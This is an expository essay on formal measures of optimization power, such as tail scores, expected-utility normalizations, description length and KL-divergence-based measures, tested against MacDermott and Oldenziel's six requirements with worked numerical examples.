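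Unlike the tail score, this score depends on how much better an outcome is. If place 8 is worth 100 and the other places keep their values, reaching place 8 scores 2.64. The score for place 7 drops from 1.09 to −0.28, because its utility of 7 is now below the average of 16.

The score is no longer in bits, though, and a rare disaster can shrink the differences between the scores of all other outcomes. Suppose one option in a thousand leads to a crash with a utility of −10,000, while the others remain equally divided among the eight places. The standard deviation rises to 316. Place 8 then scores 0.04 and place 1 scores 0.02, so the score barely distinguishes an excellent ride from a terrible one.

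For a fixed set of options, this score is expected utility with a particular zero and unit. It is the same whichever utility scale we start with, but it ranks actions exactly as expected utility does.

### A share of the baseline's value

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to keep measuring optimization in bits while including utility inside the logarithm. The aim is for achieving the second best of three outcomes to count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is only slightly better than the worst.

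MacDermott and Oldenziel replaced the tail probability with the fraction of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. An added constant would change the fraction, so they measured every utility from that of the worst outcome, w:

score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ_{x′ at least as good as x} p(x′)(u(x′) − u(w)) / Σ_{all x′} p(x′)(u(x′) − u(w)) ].

On the ride to the airport, the utilities of the eight places are 0 to 7 units above the worst, for a total of 28 units. The baseline probabilities are equal, so they cancel. Place 8 accounts for 7 of the 28 units, or a quarter, so reaching it scores 2 bits. Places 7 and 8 together account for 13 units, so reaching place 7 scores 1.11 bits. Changing the unit or zero of utility does not change these scores.

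But the measure fails in the case that motivated it. When there are three outcomes, the worst adds nothing to the total, so the best and second best always make up all of it. The second best therefore scores 0 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

Making an outcome more valuable can lower its score. If place 8 is worth 100, it accounts for 99 of the 120 units of value above the worst outcome, and reaching it scores 0.28 bits instead of 2. The score falls because raising an outcome's value increases its share of the total, and the logarithm gives fewer bits for a larger share.

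MacDermott and Oldenziel instead rejected the measure because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. They argued that adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility can make the score arbitrarily low. Nearly all of the baseline's value then comes from avoiding the imaginary outcome, so the process gets almost no credit for optimizing.

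They were right that an impossible outcome changes the score, but their formula moves it in the opposite direction. Adding an impossible place 0 with a utility of −99 puts the eight real places 100 to 107 units above the worst, for a total of 828 units. Place 8 accounts for 107 of them, so reaching it scores 2.95 bits instead of 2. If place 0 has a utility of −999, the score is 2.99 bits. As place 0 gets worse, the real places become almost equally far above it, and each one's share of the utility approaches its share of the probability. The score therefore approaches the tail score of 3 bits, and the differences in utility between the real places have less and less effect on it.

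The argument does work against a simpler measure, the logarithm of the achieved utility divided by the baseline average, with both measured from the worst outcome. Reaching place 8 gives a ratio of 7/3.5, which is 1 bit. Adding place 0 at −99 changes the ratio to 107/103.5, which is 0.05 bits, and the score approaches zero as place 0 gets worse. With either measure, an outcome that can't occur changes the driver's score. It doesn't change the standard-deviation score, because an outcome that none of the options can produce doesn't affect their average or spread.

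### Utility as the length of a description

Data compression is another way to connect utility with bits. An efficient code gives short codewords to common messages. Morse code, for example, uses one dot for E and four symbols for Q. If an outcome has probability q, its ideal codeword is log₂(1/q) bits long, which is its surprisal.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) designs the code around what someone wants instead of what they expect. If someone wants a house, states of the world that contain a house get short codewords, and states with only a pile of lumber get long ones. A builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

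To get such a code from a utility function, give each outcome a target probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all the outcomes.

The codeword for x is then log₂ Z − u(x) bits long. Averaging this over the achieved distribution gives the cross-entropy, which is the average length of a description when outcomes come from p_a but the code was designed for q:

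H(p_a, q) = log₂ Z − (expected utility under p_a).

Since log₂ Z is the same for every action, each extra unit of expected utility shortens the average description by exactly one bit. The action with the highest expected utility therefore gives the shortest average description.

The expected tail score ranked a coin flip above a better certain outcome in the earlier example, where three outcomes had utilities 0, 3 and 4. Raising 2 to each utility gives 1, 8 and 16, which sum to Z = 25, so the codewords are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Getting the middle outcome for certain takes 1.64 bits, while even odds of the best and worst outcomes take 2.64 bits on average. The certain outcome now correctly ranks higher, and its 1-bit advantage equals the difference between the expected utilities, 3 and 2.

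If we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the certain outcome takes 2.33 bits and the coin flip takes 4.33. The advantage has grown to 2 bits, although the agent's preferences and the world haven't changed. MacDermott and Oldenziel concluded that the equivalence doesn't provide a useful measure of optimization in bits, because these bits are just units of utility.

Wentworth had himself pointed out that multiplying the utilities by any positive number produces another target distribution that leads to the same choices. A larger multiplier puts more of the target probability on the best outcome. In the example, doubling the utilities raises that outcome's probability from 64 to 80 per cent.

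A commenter on Wentworth's post questioned whether description length is closely related to how well someone's preferences are satisfied. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and a person hates a random quarter of them and likes all the others equally. Specifying any one state takes 100 bits, and specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58, so the person can get everything they want while compressing the world by only 0.42 bits.

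Wentworth thought this was an advantage. The person's target is very large and therefore easy to hit, and other agents would probably give up little by letting them hit it. He added that changes in utility have no absolute size, whereas compression gives a meaningful sense in which a change is large or small.

His defence works if the code gives the liked states codewords of equal length and excludes the rest. The saving of 0.42 bits is then the tail score for reaching a liked state from a baseline in which all states are equally likely. It doesn't work for a target proportional to 2^u. If the hated states have utility 0 and the liked ones have utility 1, moving from a random state to a liked one shortens the average description by a quarter of a bit. If the liked states have utility 100, the same move saves 25 bits.

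### What the equivalence is still good for

The equivalence helps more with understanding expected utility than with measuring optimization. Cross-entropy is the sum of the achieved distribution's entropy and its KL divergence from the target:

H(p_a, q) = H(p_a) + D(p_a||q).

An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore minimizes the sum of the result's entropy (its unpredictability) and its divergence from the target. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the certain outcome and the coin flip both diverge from the target by 1.64 bits, so the coin flip is worse only because it adds 1 bit of entropy.

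But an agent that can produce any distribution shouldn't copy the target. Copying it would take 1.12 bits per description on average, while always producing the best outcome takes 0.64. Maximizing expected utility is the same as matching the target as closely as possible only if the entropy is fixed. Wentworth describes a way to fix the entropy by enlarging the description. For example, an agent might be able to settle something with either a coin or a die. If someone always tosses the coin and rolls the die, and the description records both results, the entropy is the same whichever one the agent uses.

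Another reader asked how this could work for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Its utility has no upper limit, but no codeword can be shorter than 0 bits. Wentworth proposed setting a limit on the number of paperclips and then raising it. If each paperclip is worth one unit and the limit is 10, a world with 10 paperclips takes about 1 bit to describe and a world with 7 takes about 4. With a limit of 1,000, those two worlds take about 991 and 994 bits. Both lengths grow without end as the limit rises, but the difference stays at 3 bits, and only differences in length have meaning, as with utility.

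Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, had already worked in the opposite direction, starting with a probability distribution and asking what rewards it could define. They required the rewards to be real numbers, to be additive, and to be higher for more probable events. The only rewards that meet these conditions are positive multiples of the logarithm of the probability, which is the negative of the information content. In the version published in 2010, the expected utility an agent achieves is a negative cross-entropy between the distribution of its real interactions with its surroundings and its own distribution over those interactions. Requiring more probable events to be more desirable suits a distribution that represents a target, but it makes no sense for the baseline of a tail score, where the best outcomes are often the rarest.

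In a comment on Wentworth's post, MacDermott pointed out that the same cross-entropy appears in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference. In that theory, agents reduce the mismatch between their expectations and their senses both by learning about the world and by changing it. Another reader had wondered why such an agent wouldn't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. The reader tentatively answered that the agent's expectations describe a desirable world, so it has to change its surroundings to meet them.

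Bits and utility can also appear in the same calculation while remaining different quantities. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) extends expected utility theory to include the effort of finding a good action, which it expresses as information. Combining the two requires a conversion rate between bits and utility. If each bit counts as a loss of 2 units of utility, using one more bit to choose an action is worthwhile only if it raises expected utility by more than 2. Someone who doubles all the utilities must double the conversion rate too, and the agent then makes the same choice using the same number of bits. The number of bits doesn't depend on the utility scale, but it measures the effort of choosing, not how much better the outcome was.

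## Six requirements for a measure, and what satisfies them

Shannon listed the properties a measure of uncertainty should have, then proved that only entropy has them. The formulas for optimization started from an idea, and people found their faults later. In August 2023, MacDermott and Oldenziel tried Shannon's order in *Optimisation Measures*. They listed six formal requirements and an informal seventh, then worked out which formulas meet the six formal ones.

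They score an achieved distribution p_a against a baseline p and a utility function u, with a finite list of outcomes. Call the score OP(p, p_a, u), and write EU(p_a) for the average of u under p_a. The requirements apply to every baseline, every achieved distribution and every utility function:

1. Continuity: tiny changes in p, p_a or u make only tiny changes in the score.
2. Scaling: OP(p, p_a, αu) = OP(p, p_a, u) for every α > 0.
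3. Translation: OP(p, p_a, u + β) = OP(p, p_a, u) for every β.
4. Zero: OP(p, p_a, u) = 0 whenever EU(p_a) = EU(p).
5. Monotonicity: OP(p, p_a, u) > OP(p, p_b, u) whenever EU(p_a) > EU(p_b).
6. Linearity: OP(p, t·p_a + (1 − t)·p_b, u) = t·OP(p, p_a, u) + (1 − t)·OP(p, p_b, u) for every t from 0 to 1.

The requirements include invariance to scaling and translation because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. This invariance doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between agents with different goals, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had argued that no measure could. Suppose two otherwise identical agents have different tasks, one easy and one impossible. It is unclear whether a universal scale should rate them equally, because they are the same machine, or rate the first higher, because it succeeds. The reply was that the first probably has more optimization power,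 and that an unfair comparison between two goals is no reason to let the score for a single goal depend on how its utilities are written.

Another commenter doubted that the unit is arbitrary. Real systems may take better actions more often without always taking the best one. The size of the utilities would then indicate how big a difference has to be before the system responds to it. Someone asked how to find that scale, but nobody answered there.

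Zero and monotonicity together give the score the same sign as the change in expected utility. Monotonicity also excludes a trivial formula that gives +1 to every improvement and −1 to every change for the worse. Linearity means that the overall score is the average of the scores for individual outcomes, just as entropy is the average of surprisals.

The informal requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility functions directly. Information does this for probability, while odds only restate it. The "not weird" condition is meant to exclude formulas like the share of the baseline's value, which can be changed by an outcome that can't happen.

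### What the six leave open

Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures* identifies every formula that meets the six. Each utility function u belongs to a family, which contains all the functions αu + β with α > 0 and represents a single set of preferences. The proposition is that the six requirements hold exactly when

OP(p, p_a, u) = the average of v under p_a,

where v is one member of u's family, chosen by a rule that varies continuously with the baseline and the family, and chosen so that v averages 0 under the baseline.

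The proof uses the requirements one or two at a time.

1. Any gamble is a mixture of guaranteed outcomes. By linearity, its score is therefore the average of the scores those outcomes would get if they were certain. Call the score of a certain outcome x v(x).
2. By scaling and translation, v is the same whichever member of the family we start from, so it depends only on the baseline and the family.
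3. By monotonicity, averages of v rank gambles in the same order as averages of u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that two utility functions which rank all gambles alike can differ only in unit and zero, so v = αu + β for some positive α.
4. A process that leaves the baseline as it was doesn't change expected utility. By the zero requirement it scores 0, so v averages 0 under p.
5. The score is continuous for guaranteed outcomes in particular, so v is continuous too.

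Conversely, any v chosen in this way gives a score with all six properties, because averages are linear, v ranks gambles as u does, and v's average under the baseline is 0 by construction.

Filling in the value of β gives a more revealing version:

OP(p, p_a, u) = (EU(p_a) − EU(p)) / c(p, u).

Here c is a positive unit. Doubling all the utilities doubles c, and adding a constant to them leaves it unchanged. Only c is left to choose. On the ride to the airport, with the place numbers as utilities, a driver who reaches place 8 gains 3.5 over random driving. If c is the distance from the worst utility to the best, which is 7, that driver scores 0.5. If c is the standard deviation, 2.29, the driver scores 1.53. The scores for the eight places are equally spaced for any choice of c, because the utilities are.

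A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had recommended this conclusion three months before the proof, writing that anyone who wants a measure based on utility should give up on bits and make the score linear in utility. The commenter suggested measuring weak optimizers, for which the whole distribution matters, in standard deviations of the baseline. For strong optimizers, which get close to the best possible result, the commenter suggested a scale from 0 at the baseline average to 1 at the maximum. On that scale, place 8 scores 1 and place 7 scores 0.71.

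### Repairs at the edges

No formula meets all six requirements if they are taken literally, because some utility functions give every outcome the same value. Every gamble has the same expected utility under such a function, so the zero requirement makes every score under it 0. Multiplying an ordinary utility function by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on leaves the score unchanged, by the scaling requirement. But the resulting functions approach one that is 0 everywhere, so the score must approach 0, by the continuity requirement. Since the score is also constant, it must be 0 for the original function. Every process would therefore score 0 for every goal, which contradicts the monotonicity requirement.

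The first published version of the scaling requirement allowed α = 0, which would have produced the same collapse in one step. A reader pointed out that α should be strictly positive, and the post now requires this. However, continuity still implies the α = 0 case, as the limit when α approaches 0.

The proposition and its proof hold once constant utility functions are excluded. Excluding them loses nothing, since an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has nothing to optimize.

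MacDermott and Oldenziel offer a formula as an example that meets all six requirements, but it needs a larger repair. They fix two outcomes, x₁ and x₂, and divide the gain in expected utility by u(x₁) − u(x₂). A reader had already corrected an earlier version, in which adding a constant to the utilities changed the result. The corrected version still has a fault, because the divisor is negative whenever x₁ is worse than x₂. If x₁ is place 1 and x₂ is place 8, the divisor is −7, so a driver who reaches place 8 scores −0.5 and one who reaches place 1 scores +0.5. Swapping the two outcomes corrects the signs for this passenger but reverses them for one with the opposite preferences, and the formula has to work for both. Taking the absolute value doesn't work either, because the divisor is 0 for anyone indifferent between x₁ and x₂, and every improvement then scores infinity.

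Other divisors do work. The standard deviation of utility under the baseline is positive as long as the utility function isn't constant and the baseline has full support, meaning that it gives every outcome a positive probability. Without full support it can be 0, as it is for a parked car that is certain to stay where it is. The distance from the worst utility to the best works for every baseline, but it brings back the sensitivity to impossible outcomes. If somebody adds an imaginary place worth −992 to the ride, the distance grows from 7 to 1,000 and the best driver's score falls from 0.5 to 0.0035. None of the six requirements rules this out, because none involves comparing one list of outcomes with another.

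### Evidence, not impossibility

The proposition in *Optimisation Measures* shows that the six formal requirements leave only expected utility with a chosen zero and unit. This is weaker than the introduction's claim that the requirements can't all hold at once, because the proposition doesn't rule out a formula of this kind that also meets the seventh requirement, being interesting. MacDermott and Oldenziel doubt that one exists, and call the proposition "moderately strong evidence" that any measure with the six properties lacks the seventh. They allow, though, that a unit that depends on the baseline and the utilities in some subtler way might be worth having.

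The standard deviation gives some idea of what such a unit could offer. A standard inequality in probability theory gives a random draw at most a 1 in 1 + k² chance of landing k or more standard deviations above its average. If a process scores 3 on this measure, a random draw from the baseline would therefore match or exceed its expected utility at most one time in ten. Expected utility alone doesn't show how rare such a result is. The bound is loose, though, since for place 8 it gives a chance of at most 30 per cent, while the true figure is 12.5. And for a fixed baseline and goal, the score still ranks every plan exactly as expected utility does.

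That last limitation holds even without linearity. Suppose two gambles have the same expected utility. By monotonicity, an arbitrarily small improvement to either one makes it score higher than the other, so by continuity their original scores must be equal. For a given baseline and goal, then, any score that meets the other requirements depends only on expected utility and rises with it. Linearity also requires the graph of score against expected utility to be a straight line, so dropping it can change the shape of the graph but not the ranking of plans.

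MacDermott and Oldenziel give three reasons their project might be misguided. Utility functions may already be the right concept, since they directly describe what an agent is optimizing, whereas probabilities don't directly measure information. Altair may be right that the concept needs only an ordering. Or, by following the analogy with Shannon, they may be putting elegance before substance, and it would be better to start from a specific use and see which quantity it needs. In the comments, Altair took a position between the first two, arguing that maximizing a utility function is optimization with additional structure.

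### The least disturbance that would do as well

If one requirement has to go, MacDermott and Oldenziel would drop linearity. They credit the replacement to Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations. His idea starts from a measure of disturbance, which is how much a process changes the probabilities of outcomes regardless of whether the change is good. The optimization is then the least disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score for an improvement is

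OP⁺ = the smallest D(p||p′) among all distributions p′ with EU(p′) ≥ EU(p_a).

Consider again the three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, which showed the expected tail score preferring a coin flip to a better plan. The baseline averages 2.33, and an action that guarantees the middle outcome raises this to 3. Guaranteeing an outcome is a drastic change, but a much gentler one does as well. Moving one sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which also average 3. The divergence is

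D(p||p′) = ⅓·log₂ 2 + ⅓·log₂ 1 + ⅓·log₂ ⅔ = 0.138 bits,

and no other distribution that averages at least 3 has less. The action therefore scores 0.138 bits. Everything else it did to the probabilities was, in *Optimisation Measures*' phrase, "wasted motion".

The measure satisfies monotonicity for improvements. Consider the distribution that reaches a given target with the least divergence from the baseline. Mixing a little of the baseline into it reduces that divergence and lowers its expected utility only slightly. Any lower target can therefore be reached with less divergence, so it gets a lower score.

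So far, a process that makes things worse scores 0, since the baseline does better. To get negative scores, MacDermott and Oldenziel subtract a second quantity, the least disturbance needed to turn p_a into a distribution at least as good as the baseline. The coin flip between the worst and best outcomes averages 2, below the baseline's 2.33. Raising the chance of the best outcome from 50 to 58.3 per cent would bring the average up to the baseline's. This is a disturbance of 0.02 bits, so the coin flip scores −0.02. The measure ranks these two actions as the agent does.

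For losses, a higher expected utility doesn't always mean a higher score. A gamble with a 68 per cent chance of the middle outcome and a 32 per cent chance of the worst has an expected utility of 2.04, slightly more than the coin flip. But repairing its loss takes 0.04 bits, so the gamble scores −0.04 and ranks below the coin flip. MacDermott and Oldenziel prove monotonicity in detail only for improvements. They describe the case of losses as similar, but this example shows that monotonicity can fail there. The number of bits a repair takes depends on how p_a spreads its probability over the outcomes, not only on its expected utility.

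With both parts in place, going from p to q always scores as much as going from q to p loses. But equal rises and falls from the same starting point get scores of different sizes. If a task normally succeeds half the time, raising its chance of success to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits, while lowering it to 10 per cent scores −0.53. Guaranteed success scores infinitely many bits, and guaranteed failure only −1. MacDermott and Oldenziel note that their negative part suits accidental damage. For deliberate sabotage, they suggest using the least disturbance that would have done at least as much harm. The drop to 10 per cent then scores −0.74, and guaranteed failure scores minus infinity. This version also restores monotonicity for losses, because the least disturbance depends only on the expected utility of p_a.

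They found the measure interesting and "not obviously weird". It passes the test that the share of the baseline's value failed. Adding an impossible outcome with a terrible utility doesn't change the score, because no distribution that reaches the target with little disturbance would use that outcome. But adding an impossible outcome with a very high utility can reduce the score almost to 0. If the three outcomes are joined by a fourth worth 1,000 that neither the baseline nor the action ever produces, moving 0.07 per cent of the probability to it raises the average from 2.33 to 3. The divergence D(p||p′) weights each outcome by its baseline probability, so the fourth outcome adds nothing to it. The slight fall in the probabilities of the other three adds only about 0.001 bits. Guaranteeing the middle outcome therefore scores at most 0.001 bits instead of 0.138, and the score approaches 0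 as the fourth outcome's utility rises. The result is almost the same if the fourth outcome has a tiny positive probability, so that the baseline has full support. By the standard that MacDermott and Oldenziel applied to the earlier formula, it is weird for the score to depend on an outcome that never happens.

### Swapping the two distributions

Garrabrant's idea works with the two distributions in either order. The order makes little difference to modest improvements and a great deal to near-perfect ones. For a fair coin whose chance of success somebody raises, the two versions give:

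| Chance of success | D(p\|\|p′), bits | D(p′\|\|p), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.208 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.737 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 2.329 | 0.919 |
| 99.9% | 3.984 | 0.989 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

The 90 per cent row comes from

D(p||p′) = ½·log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½·log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.737

D(p′||p) = 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531.

An observer sees the results one by one and has to decide whether the coin is fair or succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Each result provides an average of 0.737 bits of evidence for the correct answer if the coin is fair, and 0.531 bits if it is the 90 per cent coin. The same reasoning explains the bottom row, which compares a fair coin with one that always succeeds. A fair coin soon fails, and a single failure refutes the hypothesis that success is guaranteed. If the coin always succeeds, no result ever refutes the hypothesis that it is fair. Each success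 is only twice as likely as it would be with a fair coin, so it provides 1 bit of evidence.

Giving every guaranteed best result an infinite score seems a serious drawback. The swapped version, D(p′||p), gives such a result a score of −log₂ of the best outcome's baseline probability, the same as the tail score. The driver who always reaches place 8 therefore scores 3 bits. The swapped version also deals with impossible outcomes. Moving any probability to an outcome that the baseline excludes makes D(p′||p) infinite, so the least disturbing distribution never does it.

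But the swapped version isn't continuous. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3.999 and 4, and a process always produces the best. Only certainty of the best outcome does as well, so the score is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the middle utility rises to 4, the top two outcomes tie, an even mixture of them does equally well, and the score drops to 0.585 bits. In the original order both scores are infinite, so there is no jump. The original measure is continuous, but it gives infinite scores and can be distorted by imagining impossible prizes. The swapped measure is finite and robust, but it jumps when outcomes tie for first place.

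For targets below the maximum, the swapped version has a neat solution. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) proves it for models that generate images from text. There the baseline is the distribution of images a model would normally produce for a prompt, and a separate program gives each image a reward for how well it fits. The aim is to raise the average reward to a chosen target while changing the model's output as little as possible. The unique solution is to multiply the probability of each outcome by e^(βu), where u is its reward, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The number β is just large enough to reach the target. For any other distribution q that reaches it, with p′ standing for the solution,

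D(q||p) = D(p′||p) + D(q||p′) + β·(EU(q) − target).

The last two terms are never negative, so q disturbs the baseline at least as much as p′ does.

In the three-outcome example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the multipliers that give an average utility of 3 are 1, 2.28 and 3. The probabilities become 16, 36 and 48 per cent, and the score is 0.123 bits, slightly less than in the original order.

β itself is a poor measure of optimization power, because doubling all the utilities halves the β needed to reach the same result, while the divergence stays at 0.123 bits. β does behave like the optimizing power k in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, but the conditions in that paper allow more than one way of concentrating probability. They describe what more power does but don't define a unit of it.

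*Measuring Goal-Directedness* arrives at the same quantity through prediction. In its running example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. To measure how strongly the mouse pursues the cheese, MacDermott and his colleagues predict its moves with a family of models, each of which multiplies the weight of an option by e^(βu). They choose the β that predicts best and subtract the accuracy of a coin toss from that model's accuracy. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always heads for it scores 0.69, or 1 bit. With a single decision, the score equals the smallest D(p′||p) that achieves the mouse's expected utility, where the baseline p gives every option equal probability.

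This also answers the earlier question of where the scale of a utility function could come from. If β stays at 1, doubling the utilities makes a mouse that always finds the cheese look more goal-directed, because the model predicts its moves more confidently. If β is fitted to the behaviour, doubling the utilities makes no difference, since twice the utility with half the β is the same model.

The published version differs in having no minus sign, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. The reasoning is that such consistent failure is not an accident. The paper suggests multiplying the score by −1 whenever a system does worse than random choice, which would make the measure consistent with monotonicity.

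### What mixing does to a divergence

On the ride to the airport, an even chance of two places had a smaller divergence from the baseline than certainty of either one. The same happens with the ten toys and their 1,024 equally likely arrangements. One robot always produces one arrangement, and a second robot always produces another. Each has a divergence D(p_a||p) of 10 bits. If a coin toss decides which robot to use, the divergence is log₂ 512, or 9 bits.

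The missing bit is the result of the coin toss, which an observer can always tell from the arrangement. In general, a mixture's divergence is lower than the average divergence of its components by the information that the outcome gives about which component produced it. The shortfall would be smaller if the two robots sometimes produced the same arrangements, because the outcome would then give less information about the coin. It would be zero if they behaved identically. An equal mixture of all 1,024 arrangements loses the full 10 bits because it is the same as the baseline.

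Garrabrant's measure takes the minimum over many distributions, so it needs its own example. With a fair coin as the baseline, leaving the coin alone scores 0 bits, and raising the chance of success to 90 per cent scores 0.737 bits. Doing each half the time gives a 70 per cent chance of success, which scores 0.126 bits, about a third of the 0.368 bits that linearity would require. If a process raises expected utility by a small number k of the baseline's standard deviations, the score is about 0.72·k² bits in either order, so doubling a small gain roughly quadruples the score.

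MacDermott and Oldenziel compare the result to having entropy without surprisal. Each guaranteed outcome has a score, but averaging those scores doesn't give the score of a gamble.

A reader asked whether linearity could be weakened instead of dropped. A footnote had already suggested convexity, which requires only that a mixture never scores more than the average of its parts. A convex score could be what the theory of infra-Bayesianism calls an infra-expectation, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of just one. MacDermott and Oldenziel hadn't looked into this. Garrabrant's measure is convex when both parts of the mixture beat the baseline, but not for losses. For example, lowering a fair coin's chance of landing on the desired side to 10 per cent scores −0.531. Doing so half the time, and otherwise leaving the coin alone, scores −0.119, which is more than the average of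 −0.531 and 0, or −0.266.

### The measures side by side

The table assumes that the utility function isn't constant and that the baseline has full support. Altair's ratio, as *Optimisation Measures* adapts it, is the gain in expected utility divided by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility, which must not be 0. The saving in description length is the reduction in bits relative to the baseline. For losses, the D(p||p′) row uses the amount of repair needed, and the D(p′||p) row uses the least disturbance that would do at least as much harm, both with a minus sign.

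| Measure | Continuity | Scaling | Translation | Zero | Monotonicity | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected tail score | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Share of the baseline's value | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Saving in description length | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Altair's ratio | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gain in standard deviations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
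| Garrabrant's measure, D(p\|\|p′) | yes | yes | yes | yes | gains only | no |
| Garrabrant's measure, D(p′\|\|p) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The expected tail score fails the continuity requirement because of ties. Reaching place 7 scores 2 bits if the passenger likes place 6 even slightly less, but 1.42 bits if the passenger likes them equally. The score also fails the zero requirement, and subtracting the 1.09 bits that random driving averages doesn't fix this. An even gamble between places 4 and 5 has the same expected utility as random driving, but it would then score −0.25 bits.

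Those failures count against the tail score only if the requirements are the right ones. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* was "very confused" about why anyone would accept the zero and monotonicity requirements. Suppose someone wants as much income as possible and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so monotonicity requires it to score higher, even though the robbery is much harder to carry out.

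The reply in the thread granted that it is reasonable to measure how difficult a result is to achieve, but gave two reasons to measure how desirable it is instead. First, one might want to give credit only for useful optimization. If a robber neither enjoys the work nor makes much money from it, its difficulty is not very impressive. Second, people choose among their options by value, not difficulty, so the value of what they achieve can be a rough guide to how wide a range of options they had, while its difficulty is a poor one. The second reason, which the reply presented as an afterthought, is weaker because a person who takes the job may or may not have been able to commit the robbery.

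The objection also applies to measures that aren't based on utility. Suppose that without any effort there is a 1 in 4 chance of ending up with the job, which pays 2,000 dollars, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of a successful robbery, which yields 500. Otherwise the income is zero. The job's tail score is 2 bits and the robbery's is 1.99, because the outcomes at least as good as the robbery include the job. Optimization power is relative to a standard, and with income as the standard, the robbery shows little of it. The robbery would score high only under a different standard, such as having that particular victim's wallet.

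MacDermott and Oldenziel's side of the discussion was willing to drop zero and monotonicity, but not scaling and translation. The four remaining requirements would admit plain surprisal, which gives the robbery 10 bits and the job 2, and would give the same scores if the person had wanted to stay poor. Anyone who dropped zero and monotonicity would need a conceptual argument about what the measure is for, to narrow the search again.

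## Adding bits across tasks, stages and attempts

People often add up bits of optimization, but none of the six requirements involves more than one task. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay listed adding across independent systems as one of the tail score's nice properties. Surprisals of independent events do add, so whether tail scores add depends on what "at least this well" means for two tasks taken together.

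Suppose Ann reaches place 8 in one city, which scores 3 bits, and Bob reaches place 5 in another, which scores 1 bit. Suppose also that a pair of rides counts as at least as good as theirs only if it is at least as good in both cities. Four of the 64 possible pairs qualify, those with place 8 in Ann's city and place 5, 6, 7 or 8 in Bob's. The tail probability is 4/64, so the pair scores 4 bits, the sum of the separate scores. Scores add this way for any two tasks that are independent in the baseline, because their tail probabilities multiply.

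Only the baseline has to be independent. With this ranking, Ann's and Bob's expected tail scores still add if the two coordinate, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The commenter who proposed averaging tail scores wasn't sure whether the averages would add.

When the baseline links the two tasks, summing counts something twice. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Oldenziel wrote down a quantity for this, modelled on mutual information, which measures how much two variables reveal about each other. It is the baseline average of

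log₂ [ p(both parts at least as good) / (p(first part at least as good) · p(second part at least as good)) ].

For any one outcome, the logarithm is the summed score minus the joint score. Suppose a father tidies two rooms on one evening in four and neither room on the others. Each tidy room scores 2 bits, but the two together score only 2 bits, because whenever one is tidy, the other is too. The sum is 4 bits, which is 2 bits too high, so the logarithm is 2 bits.

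### Pairs that nobody can rank

The part-by-part ranking can't compare places 8 and 5 with places 5 and 8, or either of them with 6 and 6. Of the 2,016 possible comparisons between two different pairs of endings, it leaves 784 undecided. For longer lists of tasks, it leaves almost every comparison undecided. If two people each toss a hundred coins, the chance that one of them does at least as well as the other on every coin is less than one in a trillion.

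Altair's framework rules out such gaps by requiring a complete ranking, with ties allowed. Without one, we can't tell whether to credit a process for getting above a given state. But once the ranking is complete, adding the bits gives the wrong totals.

Altair's example of three coins ranked by the number of heads shows that the bits for separate outcomes don't always add up to the bits for the combined outcome. Scored coin by coin, a head gets 1 bit and a tail gets 0, so two heads and a tail add up to 2 bits. Ranked by the total number of heads, the same result scores only 1 bit. Altair points out that N heads in N tosses score N bits, while any smaller nonzero number of heads scores fewer bits than there are heads.

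Changing the ranking can't fix this. On any complete ranking, random results average at most 1.44 bits. A random ride averages 1.09 bits, so if scores added, two random rides would total 2.18 bits on average, above the limit.

Ranking the pairs by their summed scores doesn't help either. Ann and Bob's rides sum to 4 bits, but eight of the 64 pairs have a sum at least that high, so their tail score on this ranking is 3 bits. Statisticians run into the same problem when they combine p-values. If two independent experiments each give p = 0.05, the product of the p-values is 0.0025, but chance alone produces a product that small about 1.7 per cent of the time.

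The two rankings suit different goals. It matters which coins land heads if a separate customer is waiting for each one. When a single customer wants as many heads as possible, any two heads will do, so the target is larger.

### A hundred coins

The difference grows with the number of parts. Suppose somebody gets exactly 90 per cent heads in a run of fair coins:

| Coins | Heads | Score coin by coin (bits) | Score by total heads (bits) | Score by total, per coin |
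|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 6.5 | 0.654 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 55.9 | 0.559 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 535.4 | 0.535 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 5,316.1 | 0.532 |

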